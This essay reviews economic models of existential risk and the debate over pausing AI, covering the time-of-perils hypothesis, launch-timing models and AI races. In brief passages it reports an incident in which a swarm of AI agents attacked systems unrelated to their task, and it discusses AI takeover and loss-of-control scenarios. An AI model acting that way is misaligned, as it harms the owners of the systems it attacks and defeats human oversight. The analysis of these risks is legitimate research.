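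Sandberg thinks a technology's danger is easier to predict when it follows from the technology's defining feature. Anyone who knew how much energy nuclear reactions release could foresee that a nuclear bomb would be far worse than an ordinary one. He thinks prediction is hardest for general-purpose technologies such as the internet and encryption, where people still disagree about the balance of good and harm.

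The most common objection to the approach is that most important technologies are dual-use, meaning that they can serve both attack and defence. The research that leads to a vaccine may also show how a virus evades immunity, and an AI model that finds software flaws for Mozilla can find them for a criminal. This is a serious objection to speeding up biology or AI as a whole and calling it defensive, but it has much less force against narrower choices, because dual-use technologies differ greatly in how much they help each side. For example, better masks, sewage monitoring and programming languages that rule out common errors give an attacker almost no help.

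Speeding up protective technologies also has a practical advantage over banning dangerous ones, because it needs only one willing funder, while a ban fails if a single laboratory ignores it. Sandberg found no ban that had worked completely, though several had worked fairly well where the equipment was large and visible or few people wanted the technology.

Even when nobody can separate a model's protective uses from its dangerous ones, developers can give defenders access first. Anthropic's early access programme was meant to do this, and its value depends on how many flaws people repair before attackers have equally capable models. In May, Anthropic expected many other companies to have such models soon.

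## Whether faster progress raises or lowers total risk

Early access gives defenders a head start of a few months. Some people want to gain much more time by slowing AI, or technology in general, while others want to speed both up. Even if each new level of technology is more dangerous than the last, faster progress doesn't necessarily raise total risk, because a society that moves faster also spends less time at each dangerous level.

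### Less time at each dangerous level

Trammell and Aschenbrenner show this with a model in which nobody does anything about risk. The hazard rate δ depends only on the level of technology, A, which keeps rising at a speed Ȧ. Since technology passes through every level exactly once, we can add up cumulative risk over levels instead of over time:

∫ δ(A) dt = ∫ δ(A) × (1/Ȧ) dA.

Here 1/Ȧ is the time technology takes to advance by one unit. Doubling the speed of progress at every level halves the time spent at each level, and therefore halves cumulative risk.

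Suppose three stages remain before technology becomes completely safe, each lasting 50 years, with hazard rates of 0.1, 0.3 and 0.1 per cent a year. The cumulative hazard is 0.25, so the chance of catastrophe is 22 per cent. If each stage lasts only 25 years, the chance falls to 12 per cent. But faster progress raises the chance of catastrophe in the first 50 years from 5 per cent to about 10, because people reach the worst stage sooner. In a talk in January 2025, Trammell and Aschenbrenner called this the "illusion of risky growth".

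The example ends with a safe stage. If the hazard rate instead never heads towards zero, catastrophe is certain, and a temporary burst of faster progress can change only when it happens. Civilization would last 10,000 years on average at a constant hazard of 0.01 per cent a year, but only 100 years at 1 per cent. Someone who cares mostly about the next few centuries could therefore want to stay at a safer level for as long as possible.

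A permanent increase in speed can sometimes turn certain ruin into likely survival. If the hazard rate is 0.01/A and A grows as 1 + t, the hazard falls so slowly that its sum over all time is infinite, and ruin is certain. If A instead grows as (1 + t)², the sum is 0.01 and the chance of survival is 99 per cent.

Stopping technological progress for good fixes the hazard rate at some positive level, so catastrophe eventually happens even if later technology would have been safe. Trammell and Aschenbrenner imagine a disaster that sets the world's technology back to 1924. The hazard rate might then be lower than it is now, but people would have to live through the nuclear standoffs and the dangers of biotechnology again, and with enough repeats one of them would end in catastrophe. However, the model leaves out other kinds of progress. A society that stopped inventing could still dismantle weapons,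 sign treaties and learn from accidents.

The effect of a temporary pause depends on whether people later make up the lost ground. In the three-stage example, ten extra years in the first stage raise cumulative risk from 0.25 to 0.26 if everything afterwards happens ten years later. If people instead catch up by getting through the second stage in 40 years, cumulative risk falls to 0.23, because they spend ten more years in the first stage and ten fewer in the second, where risk is highest. But this assumes that hurrying through the second stage does not itself add risk.

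### When the danger comes from inventing

So far the danger has been a state risk, like that of a nuclear arsenal. Trammell and Aschenbrenner represent transition risk by letting the hazard rate depend on the speed of progress:

δ = f(A) × Ȧ^ζ,

where f(A) is how dangerous inventions are at that level of technology, and ζ (zeta) is how strongly the danger responds to speed. Since the time spent per unit of technology is still 1/Ȧ, the cumulative risk of a given stretch of progress is proportional to

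Ȧ^(ζ−1).

Doubling the speed therefore multiplies that risk by 0.71 if ζ is 0.5, leaves it unchanged if ζ is 1, and multiplies it by 1.41 if ζ is 1.5. If ζ is 0, speed adds no danger, and the risk is a state risk.

In the middle case, suppose three inventions lie ahead, each with a 5 per cent chance of destroying civilization. The chance of surviving all three is 0.95³, or about 86 per cent, whether people make them in three years or in 300. If people stop after the first, the chance is 95 per cent. Slowing down doesn't change the risk, but stopping makes it much lower, which is the reverse of what state risk implies. Bostrom's urn works this way if each draw is independent.

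Nobody knows the value of ζ for AI or biotechnology. It would be above 1 if, say, a fixed number of inspectors missed more problems because they had to check twice as many experiments at once. It could be below 1 if the same precautions protected against several dangers. Trammell and Aschenbrenner note that one sewage-monitoring system can detect escapes from many experiments, whereas every laboratory needs its own safety equipment.

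### When safety improves by the calendar

So far, safety has been part of technology and has moved at the same speed. Trammell and Aschenbrenner give a counterexample in which it doesn't. The hazard rate is

δ = A × (1 + t)^−2,

so more technology always means more danger, while something else makes the world safer as time passes, however fast technology moves. It could be policy, or a set of protective tools that nobody can hurry.

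If A grows as (1 + t)^0.5, the hazard rate is (1 + t)^−1.5, cumulative risk is 2, and the chance of survival is exp(−2), or 13.5 per cent. If A grows faster, as (1 + t)^1.5, the hazard rate is (1 + t)^−0.5, which falls so slowly that cumulative risk is infinite and the chance of survival is zero. If technology stayed at its starting level, cumulative risk would be 1 and the chance of survival 37 per cent, so stopping progress would be the safest of the three.

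The exact percentages apply only to the example, but it shows that the argument for speed holds only if nearly everything that affects risk speeds up together. Some protections plausibly do speed up, since AI can help researchers study AI and better biology produces better vaccines. Others take a certain amount of time whatever the state of technology, such as negotiating a treaty, passing a law or watching how a product behaves over several years of use.

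Trammell and Aschenbrenner would support government measures against particular risks if these did little to slow progress in general. They also expect richer societies to buy more safety, which would strengthen the case for growth, but that depends on how well governments respond.

### How much risk is worth taking for growth

Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, treats progress as a gamble and asks how far to take it. He uses illustrative figures for an AI technology that makes consumption grow by 10 per cent a year but carries a 1 per cent chance of extinction for every year people use it. Because each step forward adds risk, the main decision is where to stop rather than how fast to go.

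In this model it is worth continuing for as long as

v < g/δ,

where g is the growth rate, δ is the yearly risk, and v is the value of a year of life divided by a year's consumption. Jones puts the value of a year of life in the United States at about $250,000 and consumption at about $40,000 per person, so v is roughly 6. Since g/δ is 10, people should start using the AI. Life becomes more valuable relative to consumption as they get richer, and they should stop when v reaches 10.

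How soon that happens depends on how quickly the benefit of extra money declines. If every doubling of consumption adds the same amount of wellbeing, people should use the AI for 40 years, which would make them 55 times as rich but carry a one-in-three risk of extinction. Under another common assumption, that wellbeing has an upper limit, they should stop after four and a half years, when they would be 57 per cent richer and would have run a 4 per cent risk. If the risk is 2 per cent a year instead of 1, g/δ is only 5, and they should never start using the AI.

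Jones also considers a single gamble that people either take or refuse. If wellbeing has an upper limit, the highest extinction risk they would accept is 4.9 per cent for 10 per cent growth, and only 7.1 per cent for infinite consumption. But if AI also halves the death rate, so that people live for 200 years on average instead of 100, the acceptable risk rises to 29 per cent. Longer life is a gain of the same kind as avoiding extinction, and it doesn't lose its value as people get richer.

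The result may depend more on how Jones adds up welfare than on AI itself. His calculation treats a one-in-ten chance that everyone dies as no worse than the certain death of a tenth of the population. He acknowledges that many people would disagree, as Parfit surely would have. He also leaves out safety research that might make the gamble less dangerous.

*The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) examines a world run by advanced AI in which nobody tries to reduce the risk and the hazard rate rises with consumption. In the simplest version, the expected time until extinction is

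√(π/(2εg)),

where ε is how strongly the hazard responds to growth in consumption. Making the economy grow four times as fast halves the expected time. This is the case in which the world never becomes safe, so growth changes only the date of extinction. The paper also finds, like Jones, that if extra consumption loses its value quickly enough, people should tolerate very little existential risk, however fast AI makes the economy grow.

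The economist Matt Clancy asked a similar question about science as a whole in *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risks* (2023). He weighed the health and income that science brings against the danger that it will help people engineer pandemics, using forecasts from experts and professional forecasters. He found that the benefits clearly outweigh the danger if one leaves out the small chance that civilization ends. Once he included that chance, the answer depended on how much one values the distant future and on whose forecasts one believes, since the forecasts differ greatly. If further science would eventually end the danger from engineered pandemics, slowing science would also delay that safety, as in Trammell and Aschenbrenner's first model.

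### When to launch superintelligence

AI could also reduce other dangers. If a very capable system could prevent nuclear war and engineered pandemics, launching it would carry a one-off transition risk, but people would face a continuing state risk from those dangers until the launch. Damon Binder sets out this trade-off in *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (2021), where AGI (artificial general intelligence) means AI about as capable as people across most tasks. Waiting another year is worthwhile if that year's safety research would reduce the launch risk by more than the other dangers would add.

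Suppose that launching now carries a 10 per cent risk of extinction, that each year of research removes a fifth of the remaining launch risk, and that a successful launch would end all other existential risk. If those other risks come to 0.1 per cent a year, the best time to launch is after about 14 years, when the launch risk has fallen below half a per cent. If they come to 1 per cent a year, the best time is after about four years.

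Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, reaches a much less patient answer. Superintelligence is AI far more capable than any person. He compares launching it to risky surgery for a fatal heart condition, because about 170,000 people die every day and advanced AI might cure most of what kills them. He assumes that people now have 40 years left on average, and that AI could keep everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old, which would give them about 1,400. If x is the chance that the launch kills everyone, launching immediately raises life expectancy whenever

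(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40,

which is true for any risk below about 97 per cent.

One comparison is between launching AGI now and never launching it. When Bostrom allows for safety research, a delay is often best, though usually of less than ten years. An early launch is favoured if the research is very fast, because the risk soon becomes small, or very slow, because waiting achieves little. He expects safety work to go fastest once researchers have the real system to study. In many of his scenarios he therefore recommends being "swift to harbor, slow to berth", meaning that people should reach AGI quickly and then pause for some months or a few years before using it widely.

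Bostrom's calculations are about the lifespans of people alive today, and he leaves the interests of future generations to later work. For the average person with 40 years left, each year of waiting carries about a 2.5 per cent chance of death. For humanity as a whole, a year of waiting might carry an existential risk of 0.1 per cent. In the example with a 10 per cent launch risk, the first year of safety research reduces that risk by two percentage points. That isn't enough to justify a year's wait for the average person, but it is 20 times the reduction needed to justify it for humanity as a whole. Anyone who is mainly worried about existential risk should therefore be willing to wait much longer than Bostrom's tables suggest.

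In *full speed ahead*, the mathematician Olle Häggström, a long-standing admirer of Bostrom, attacks Bostrom's paper as an argument for accelerating AI, which he finds abhorrent in present circumstances. This is a little unfair, because the paper also recommends a pause, but Bostrom does find that reaching AGI quickly is often best.

Such models are also sensitive to small modeling choices and coding errors. In *'The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk'*, Tom Houlden extended Jones's model to include safety progress during a pause. In August 2025 he reported an error in the code behind his table of best pauses. With the corrected code, pausing was best in some cases where it had not been before.

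### The dispute over pausing AI

People who disagree about pausing AI often have different cases in mind. If the danger comes from launching a powerful system, and safety research depends more on time than on better models, a slowdown lowers total risk. If nobody would use the extra time well, a slowdown only postpones the same risk. If the greater danger comes from nuclear weapons and pathogens, and AI would help control them, every year of delay adds risk.

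The value of slowing down depends on what people would do with the extra time, as Amodei's own change of mind shows. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) says that calls for a pause made little sense in 2023, because the models of the time couldn't deceive people or carry out cyberattacks to any serious degree. Amodei compares studying them to learn about dangerous AI to studying human psychology with experiments on bacteria. He thinks researchers can learn a great deal from today's models, and that an extra year or two before AI reaches critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk. This is the calendar argument, and he comes close to stating it directly when he writes that capabilities should advance slowly enough for risk prevention to keep up.

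Amodei gives two reasons for the urgency. AI has been speeding up AI research since about the summer of 2026, and in an incident involving OpenAI and the company Hugging Face, a swarm of AI agents attacked computer systems unrelated to their task. He fears that a similar swarm could take over much of the internet within 6 to 12 months. In July, 1,386 employees of leading AI companies had already signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which asks the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for a deliberate slowdown but does not call for the slowdown itself.

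In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) argues that a pause in AI development is infeasible. He also considers it undesirable, because it would delay great benefits and might let authoritarian states build powerful AI first. He argues that the chance of disaster depends on how carefully people build AI and is not fixed. In the terms of the transition model, he thinks people can reduce f(A), the danger of each advance.

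Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind *AI 2027*, wants to go much further. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, argues that making superintelligence safe would take many years of slowdown, far longer than the American lead over China, so it would probably need an international agreement. He would pause AI research and development as soon as possible and try very hard to negotiate one. If that failed, he would have the United States resume as slowly as it could without losing to China. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, compares the situation to driving in thick fog near the edge of the Grand Canyon and argues that the driver needs to stop the car, not just slow down.

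The best objections to a pause are practical. Bostrom lists more than a dozen ways one could backfire. The work might move to less careful countries or into secret military programmes, or the authority needed to enforce the pause might become oppressive. A temporary pause might also become permanent. Computer hardware and algorithms might keep improving in the meantime, so that AI advances suddenly when the pause ends. If ζ is 1.5, doing the same work at twice the speed after the pause would raise its risk by 41 per cent. Safety research during the pause would then have to make that work at least 29 per cent less dangerous to offset the increase.

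If one company slows down alone, its rivals can carry on. The world's level of technology then hardly changes, although the company's own models may become safer.

Anthropic has nevertheless taken some steps by itself. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes a November essay in which Amodei says the company delayed its next model's pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, by at least six weeks, from November to January. The company wanted time to improve the model's alignment and protect it better against theft. He says no incident prompted the delay, and he calls six weeks very substantial in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

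Starting training six weeks late probably delays the arrival of dangerous AI very little, because Anthropic's other research continues, and so does everyone else's. Lifland reports that the AI Futures Project's model gives a median delay of two to three days, though he thinks that estimate is slightly too low.

Amodei also proposes that companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable new model to improve later ones. Anthropic will try a 14-day wait. Lifland estimates that a 60-to-90-day wait, applied to every improvement from January 2027, would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. A 14-day wait would delay them by about two weeks and four weeks, respectively.

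Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, find that a 60-day wait would delay superintelligence by about four months and a 14-day wait by 37 days. The delays are short because researchers can keep using the previous model, which is only slightly worse. The two sets of estimates agree fairly well, but both come from the AI Futures Project's model, so both will be wrong if it is wrong about how AI speeds up research. On these figures, even the 60-day wait would add much less time than the extra year or two Amodei hopes for.

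The point of waiting is to make the next model safer, so the length of the delay isn't all that matters. A commenter on StanislavKrym's post notes that Anthropic is also moving a significant number of researchers from improving capabilities to alignment and safety. That could reduce risk even if dangerous capabilities arrived no later.

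## Whether richer societies buy enough safety

A company that moves researchers from improving capabilities to safety gives up some growth in return for lower risk. Trammell and Aschenbrenner argue that societies will accept more trades like this as they get richer, which is the reasoning behind their existential risk Kuznets curve. If they are right, humanity might have a good chance of surviving even if every new technology added some danger.

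### Why a richer society gives up more

To their simpler model, in which nobody does anything about risk, Trammell and Aschenbrenner add a planner who can make technology safer at a price. Let A be the most that people could consume with their present technology, and let x be the share of it that they do consume. They give up the rest for safety, either by paying for things like pandemic detection or by banning profitable but risky kinds of production. The hazard rate is

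δ = δ̄ × A^α × x^β,

where δ̄ is a constant, α is how strongly technology raises the hazard, and β is how strongly the hazard responds to sacrifice. If β is 2, giving up a tenth of possible consumption cuts the hazard by 19 per cent.

The model assumes that α is positive, so technology always adds danger unless people respond. It also assumes that β is larger than α, so a society could become safer by holding its consumption steady and spending all further growth on safety. If β were not larger, people could avoid catastrophe only by letting their consumption fall towards zero, which Trammell and Aschenbrenner regard as another way of destroying civilization.

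At first the planner gives up nothing, because people are poor and extra consumption is worth a lot to them. As they get richer, extra consumption matters less and they have more to lose. Once the sacrifices begin, the best policy keeps the hazard at

δ = C^(1−γ) / (βv),

where C is consumption, v is the value of civilization's future to the planner, and γ (gamma) is how quickly extra consumption loses value. If γ is 1, doubling people's consumption makes a further dollar worth half as much to them. If γ is 1.5, it makes the dollar worth about 35 per cent as much.

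Long-run survival is possible only if γ is above 1. Wellbeing then has an upper limit, so v levels off. With γ at 1.5, for example, each fourfold rise in consumption halves the hazard the planner will tolerate. Since consumption grows exponentially, the hazard falls exponentially and cumulative risk is finite. If γ is exactly 1, the hazard falls only in inverse proportion to time, which is too slow to keep cumulative risk finite. If γ is below 1, extra consumption stays so attractive that the hazard settles at a constant level, which makes eventual catastrophe certain even under the best policy.

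The result holds at any discount rate, even if the planner cares little about the distant future. Growth affects policy in much the same way as patience, because both make the future worth more compared with a little extra consumption today.

Trammell and Aschenbrenner set γ to 1.5, a central estimate in macroeconomics, though some published estimates are below 1. Economists infer γ from how people respond to fairly ordinary changes in income, but the model applies it to people many times richer than anyone they have studied. The estimates are therefore a weak basis for judging whether survival is possible, which depends on γ in the model.

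### A slow decline

Trammell and Aschenbrenner simulate the model with α at 1, β at 2, γ at 1.5 and growth of 2 per cent a year. The simulation starts in 1949, when a nuclear war between superpowers first became possible, and treats its 75th year as the present. In the simulation, the hazard rate is now about 0.1 per cent a year, peaks at nearly 0.18 per cent about 25 years from now, and eventually declines by about 0.4 per cent a year. The simulated chance of surviving indefinitely from today is about 65 per cent.

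These numbers only illustrate the argument. Trammell and Aschenbrenner took today's hazard from an often-cited figure in the economist Nicholas Stern's review of climate change, and chose the other values partly so that the peak would come about 25 years from now. The simulation is therefore not evidence that risk will peak around 2050.

The hazard could decline slowly. If it falls by 0.4 per cent a year, it takes about 173 years to halve. It falls a little faster just after the peak, but still takes about a century to return to today's level. More than 90 per cent of the remaining cumulative risk comes after the peak.

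A century after the peak, people are also giving up about 70 per cent of what they could consume for the sake of safety. They still live about twice as well as at the peak, because their technology could have made them more than seven times as rich. No society has ever given up nearly that much to avoid extinction.

Jumping ten years ahead in technology would raise the chance of survival by about 0.7 percentage points, because people would skip ten years of roughly today's risk. This small gain would require the whole world to become 22 per cent richer at once. In the December 2025 version of their paper, Trammell and Aschenbrenner conclude that the risk-minimizing growth rate is typically positive and may well be high.

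Their argument doesn't support combining fast growth with light regulation, because growth reduces risk in this model largely by leading to severe regulation sooner.

The simplest version also has the odd implication that people spend nothing on safety until the hazard peaks. Trammell and Aschenbrenner can remove this implication by assuming that the first few dollars of safety spending are extremely effective, so that people start spending early and the hazard rises and falls smoothly. In another version, safety comes from independent safeguards that must all fail before a catastrophe happens. With the same growth rate and γ, the hazard there eventually falls by 1 per cent a year instead of 0.4. How fast risk declines therefore depends heavily on how well safety measures work, which is mostly a question for engineers and biologists.

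Policy also matters when the danger comes from inventing new technologies. If people are already making sacrifices for safety, faster progress may reduce total risk by prompting stricter precautions, even in some cases where doubling the speed more than doubles the yearly hazard. In the simulation, though, people don't start making these sacrifices for another 25 years.

### How well the model answers its critics

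In *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils*, Thorstad (2022) examined an earlier version of the model, which Aschenbrenner published alone in 2020. Thorstad called it "probably the best argument" for the time of perils hypothesis but found it unconvincing, and he repeats his reasons in *High risk, low reward*.

One weakness is that the 2020 version made consumption the source of danger. This suits climate change, since people cause it by burning fuel, but those who think existential risk is high mostly fear engineered pathogens and AI, where the danger comes from technology. The 2024 model addresses this by making the hazard rise directly with technology, but people in the model can still always reduce the danger by consuming less of what their technology allows. That is a reasonable description of closing a risky factory but a poor one of stopping a terrorist who has downloaded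 a viral genome, because hardly anyone's consumption depends on what the terrorist is doing.

Thorstad also pointed out that safety research can be dangerous, as with asteroid deflection. The 2020 version had a separate safety sector whose research only made people safer. The 2024 model instead treats all technology as one package that raises the hazard overall, so it already includes any harm from safety research. But Thorstad's doubt still applies to the assumption that β is larger than α. If the two are equal, even the best policy leaves no chance of surviving indefinitely. Trammell and Aschenbrenner set that case aside because growth could not then affect survival. This is a good reason not to analyse the case, but it isn't evidence that β and α differ.

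His remaining objection is that safety is a global public good. If one country prevents an engineered pandemic, every other country benefits without contributing, so each has a reason to leave the work to others. Trammell and Aschenbrenner's 2024 model doesn't resolve this problem, because they still assume that policy is optimal. They acknowledge this, and accept that bad enough policy could reverse their conclusion.

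One can adapt the simulation to a world of several equal countries, where each causes an equal share of the hazard, bears the burden of its own sacrifices and cares only about its own people. With two countries, the chance of survival falls from 65 per cent to about 49 per cent. With 20 countries, it falls to about 2 per cent. The hazard still falls eventually, because every country becomes rich enough to care about safety, but it peaks about 110 years later and about nine times as high. Under these assumptions, cooperation between countries affects survival far more than ten years of technological progress does.

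### What people spend on safety

There is good evidence that richer people buy more safety for themselves. Americans spent about 5 per cent of national income on health care in 1960 and nearly 18 per cent in 2023. In *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk*, Clancy writes that models in which wealthy societies turn towards safety "seem consistent with data", and concludes that safety deserves more weight relative to growth over time.

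But most of the benefit of health care goes to the person who receives it, so pollution is a better comparison. American emissions of sulphur dioxide, which do much of their damage within a few hundred miles, began falling in the 1970s. American emissions of carbon dioxide, which warm the whole planet, peaked only around 2005, and global emissions were still at a record high in 2024. This is what one would expect if societies, as they get richer, buy protection from local harms well before they buy protection from global ones such as extinction.

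Ord estimated that, as of 2020, the world spent about $100 million a year specifically on reducing existential risk, or about $1.40 for every million dollars of consumption. Trammell and Aschenbrenner think this greatly understates the real effort because it leaves out the cost of regulation and much of the work done mainly to prevent smaller disasters, such as ordinary disease surveillance. They also note that three centuries ago almost nobody had the idea that humanity might destroy itself, so spending has risen from roughly nothing. This trend supports their model, but only weakly, because spending that started near zero could hardly have fallen.

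In *How much should governments pay to prevent catastrophes*, Shulman and Thornley (2023) argue that governments spend too little on preventing catastrophes, even if they ignore future generations and apply the cost-benefit tests they already use for other policies. They estimate that $400 billion of well-chosen spending over a decade would reduce the chance of an existential catastrophe in that decade from 1.85 per cent to 1.75 per cent or less.

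If the United States paid for the whole programme and counted only its own 340 million people, a reduction of 0.1 percentage points would save 340,000 American lives on average, at about $1.2 million each. American agencies routinely approve safety rules that cost more than $10 million per life saved. The programme would therefore be a bargain for the United States even if no other country contributed, so free-riding can't fully explain why it hasn't happened.

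The calculation depends on the estimated risk, which Shulman and Thornley based on Ord's educated guesses. If the money reduced risk by only a tenth as much, it would cost about $12 million to save each American life, and the costs and benefits would be about equal. Governments may be spending so little because they don't believe the estimates, because politicians expect no credit for preventing a disaster, or because few voters have asked them to do more. Economic growth alone would not change any of these conditions.

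If the estimates are about right, the world is also far from the path in the simulation. The programme would cost about 0.06 per cent of world consumption and cut the decade's risk by at least 5 per cent. In the simulation, giving up the same share of consumption would cut the risk by only about 0.13 per cent. If returns were as high as Shulman and Thornley suggest, the planner would already be spending heavily on safety instead of waiting another 25 years.

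In a May 2026 speech published by the Australian Treasury (2026), the minister Andrew Leigh, a former economics professor, also argued that markets and governments are likely to invest too little in safety. Besides the public-good problem, he cited the benefits to future generations, who can't vote or pay for protection. He wanted more economists to work on extinction risk.

### When rivals spend the money

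Wealth can also fund dangerous technology. In a forum discussion of Aschenbrenner's draft, *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, one reader objected that fear of rivals drives countries to spend on such technology no matter how rich they become. The world spent about $2.7 trillion on its armed forces in 2024, or 27,000 times Ord's figure for spending to reduce existential risk. Governments intend this military spending to protect their own people, and some of it does, but part of it pays for the nuclear arsenals that put everyone at risk.

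In the model, people want more technology because it lets them consume more, and this motive weakens as they get richer. A country's wish to stay ahead of a rival need not weaken, because its security depends on how its power compares with the rival's. If both countries become twice as rich, each can afford twice as many missiles and has as much reason to fear the other as before.

AI companies face a similar problem. Suppose two companies are equally likely to win a race to build a powerful system, and there is a 5 per cent chance that the system kills everyone. One company could delay to do more testing, which would lower that chance to 4 per cent but lower its chance of winning from 50 to 40 per cent. The delay is worthwhile only if the company values survival at least about nine times as much as winning. Growth doesn't help if it raises the value of winning as fast as it raises the value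 of survival. If both companies delayed equally, both would be safer and neither would lose ground.

In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) analyse a race between companies to build AGI. They find that giving each company more resources always brings AGI sooner, but makes it more likely to end in catastrophe on one side of a cutoff and less likely on the other. Mergers, limits on resources, ways for companies to bind themselves, and a cautious public competitor can each help in some circumstances. So making AI companies richer could raise or lower the risk, depending on the market they compete in.

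AI companies might have to give up quite little for safety if their rivals allowed them enough time. In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, Gan (2026) models a leading AI company that divides its computing power between customers, stronger models and safety research. At full speed, the company uses 5 per cent of its computing power for safety research and has a 75 per cent chance of permanently losing control of its AI. These numbers come from the judgements of the AI Futures Project, so the model can't show that the real danger is that high.

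In Gan's main alternative, the company first puts all its computing power into safety research, then follows its original development schedule several months late. Its computing power doubles every six months, so if it starts a year late, it needs an eighth of its computers to keep to that schedule instead of half, and can use many of the rest for safety. If safety research is as productive as the scenario assumes, the plan of this kind that loses the least value for customers starts with 7.5 months of safety research and gives them 4.1 per cent less value over five years.

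However, nobody knows how productive safety research is. Gan sets a limit on the monthly risk, and the final model's hazard without protection would be about 57 times that limit. Safety research would have to halve the hazard nearly six times, which takes at least 17.2 months at the assumed productivity. Development would normally take 18 months, and Gan allows 12 more before a rival catches up, so the deadline is 30 months. If research is less than 57 per cent as productive as the scenario assumes, no plan can meet both the risk limit and the deadline, however much the company is willing to spend. Productivity has much the same role here as β does for Trammell and Aschenbrenner, since a society that is willing to spend on safety may still get little of it.

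### Regulation in 2025 and 2026

Governments have begun to regulate the most advanced AI, but so far their rules require only small sacrifices. Since August 2025 the European Union has required developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce serious risks, with fines of up to 3 per cent of worldwide revenue. In September 2025 California passed a law that makes large developers publish their plans for managing catastrophic risks and report serious incidents. The maximum fine is $1 million per violation, which is at most 0.2 per cent of yearly revenue for any company subject to the full requirements.

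In December 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws he considered too burdensome, citing a race with foreign adversaries. The United States is richer per person than the European Union but has been less willing to restrict AI, perhaps because the leading companies are American and it has more to lose by slowing them. This is only one comparison, but it suggests that a country's position in a race can matter more than its wealth.

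Cooperation on other dangers has been patchy. In May 2025 the members of the World Health Organization adopted a pandemic agreement after three years of talks, but the United States had pulled out, and the agreement left the rules for sharing pathogens and the resulting vaccines to a later annex. New START expired without a replacement, and the gap in American rules on DNA screening remained.

This record doesn't settle whether the Kuznets curve is real, because people in the simulation also make no sacrifices at present. Both supporters and critics of the model would therefore expect weak regulation now. They disagree about the next few decades. If the model is right, the share of income that people give up for safety should grow steadily over that period, including for dangers that no country can deal with alone.

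### Other ways the danger might end

The time of perils hypothesis doesn't depend on economics alone. Sagan hoped that humanity would become wise enough to handle its power, and Ord developed this idea by comparing humanity to an adolescent who may yet acquire virtues such as patience, prudence and unity. In *High risk, low reward*, Thorstad tests two of these virtues and replies that neither Sagan nor Ord explains why such virtues should grow quickly or how they would reduce risk so much.

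On unity, he argues that large countries already contain at least 5 per cent of the world's people, so a fully united world would care at most 20 times as much about existential risk as such a country does now. He thinks risk would have to fall by much more than that. But only India and China have more than 5 per cent, so concern would rise by more than he allows in most countries. Even a modest increase in concern can also greatly improve the chance of survival. In the adapted simulation, uniting 20 separate countries increases concern exactly 20-fold and raises the chance of survival from about 2 per cent to 65 per cent.

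Thorstad also doubts that governments will become patient enough to make great sacrifices for people in the far future, since voters would probably reject a government much more patient than they are. That seems right, but it may not matter much, because Shulman and Thornley count only people alive today, and Trammell and Aschenbrenner's planner can discount the future as steeply as most governments do. Governments could do far more than they do now without any unusual concern for future generations.

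His argument about speed is stronger. If risk is 20 per cent a century, the chance of surviving two centuries is 64 per cent, but the chance of surviving fifty is about 1 in 70,000. With risk that high, humanity is likely to survive only if the time of perils is short, and nobody has given a detailed account of how wisdom could end it within a century or two.

Another common hope is that settling space will make humanity safer. Sagan thought every surviving civilization would have to become spacefaring, and Elon Musk gives a similar reason for wanting to settle Mars. If three self-sufficient worlds each had an independent 10 per cent chance of destruction in a century, the chance of losing all three would be only 0.1 per cent. But if there were also a 2 per cent chance of a disaster that would destroy every settled world, such as an attack by a hostile AI, the total risk would be slightly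 above 2 per cent, and adding more worlds would hardly reduce it.

Thorstad thinks the worst dangers are mostly of this second kind. Settlement protects well against asteroids and volcanoes, but Ord puts all natural risk over the next century at 1 in 10,000, a tiny part of his one-in-six total. Thorstad doubts that a few Martian colonists could hold out against a machine that had taken over Earth. He is probably right, but he is too quick to dismiss the benefit against pandemics. A trip to Mars takes more than half a year, which is a long quarantine for most diseases. The larger problem is that a colony would have to survive without supplies from Earth, and it probably couldn't do that for a very long time to come. Some writers also fear that settlements would fight wars with one another or with Earth.

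If none of the arguments for the time of perils is conclusive, we still have to decide how likely it is. Thorstad said in an online discussion that without a supporting argument he would give it less than one chance in a million, because it is a very specific claim about the distant future. *Contra Thorstad on the Mathematics of Existential Risks* replies that it is hard to justify being almost certain that humanity will never get risk close to zero. The reply seems stronger, since the hypothesis doesn't need to be likely to matter. Someone who gave the simulated Kuznets curve a 10 per cent chance of being right, and otherwise expected certain ruin, would still put the chance of indefinite survival at 6.5 per cent. But Thorstad is right that a 10 per cent chance needs support, and most of the support so far comes from models that assume governments behave well.

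Thorstad leaves out the hope that AI will end the time of perils, for instance by helping a single authority manage every other danger. He reasonably says the question is too large for his paper, but many people who expect risk to fall quickly are relying on AI to reduce it. AI could do so in years or decades, whereas a Kuznets curve would take centuries. It would also concentrate the risk in the launch of the AI and the choice of who controls it. A system that could arrive soon and would end all other existential risk would offer better odds than the simulation's 65 per cent only if its own risk of existential catastrophe were below 35 per cent.

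## What history shows about power and harm

In Trammell and Aschenbrenner's model, better technology always adds danger unless people act to reduce it. The past few centuries offer a partial test, because weapons, vehicles and cities became far more powerful and people kept patchy records of how many died.

### Deadlier weapons and safer battles

The American military historian Trevor Dupuy tried to put every weapon in history on one scale. His theoretical lethality index estimates how many people a weapon could kill or injure in an hour if they stood evenly spaced, one to each square metre. It accounts for range, accuracy, reliability, mobility, rate of fire and the harm done by each hit. *Handbook on Ground Forces Attrition in Modern Warfare* (Dupuy, Brinkerhoff and colleagues, 1986) gives hand-to-hand weapons a score of 23, an eighteenth-century flintlock 43, a First World War machine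 gun 3,463, and a one-megaton nuclear bomb about 695 million, which is about 30 million times the score for hand-to-hand weapons.

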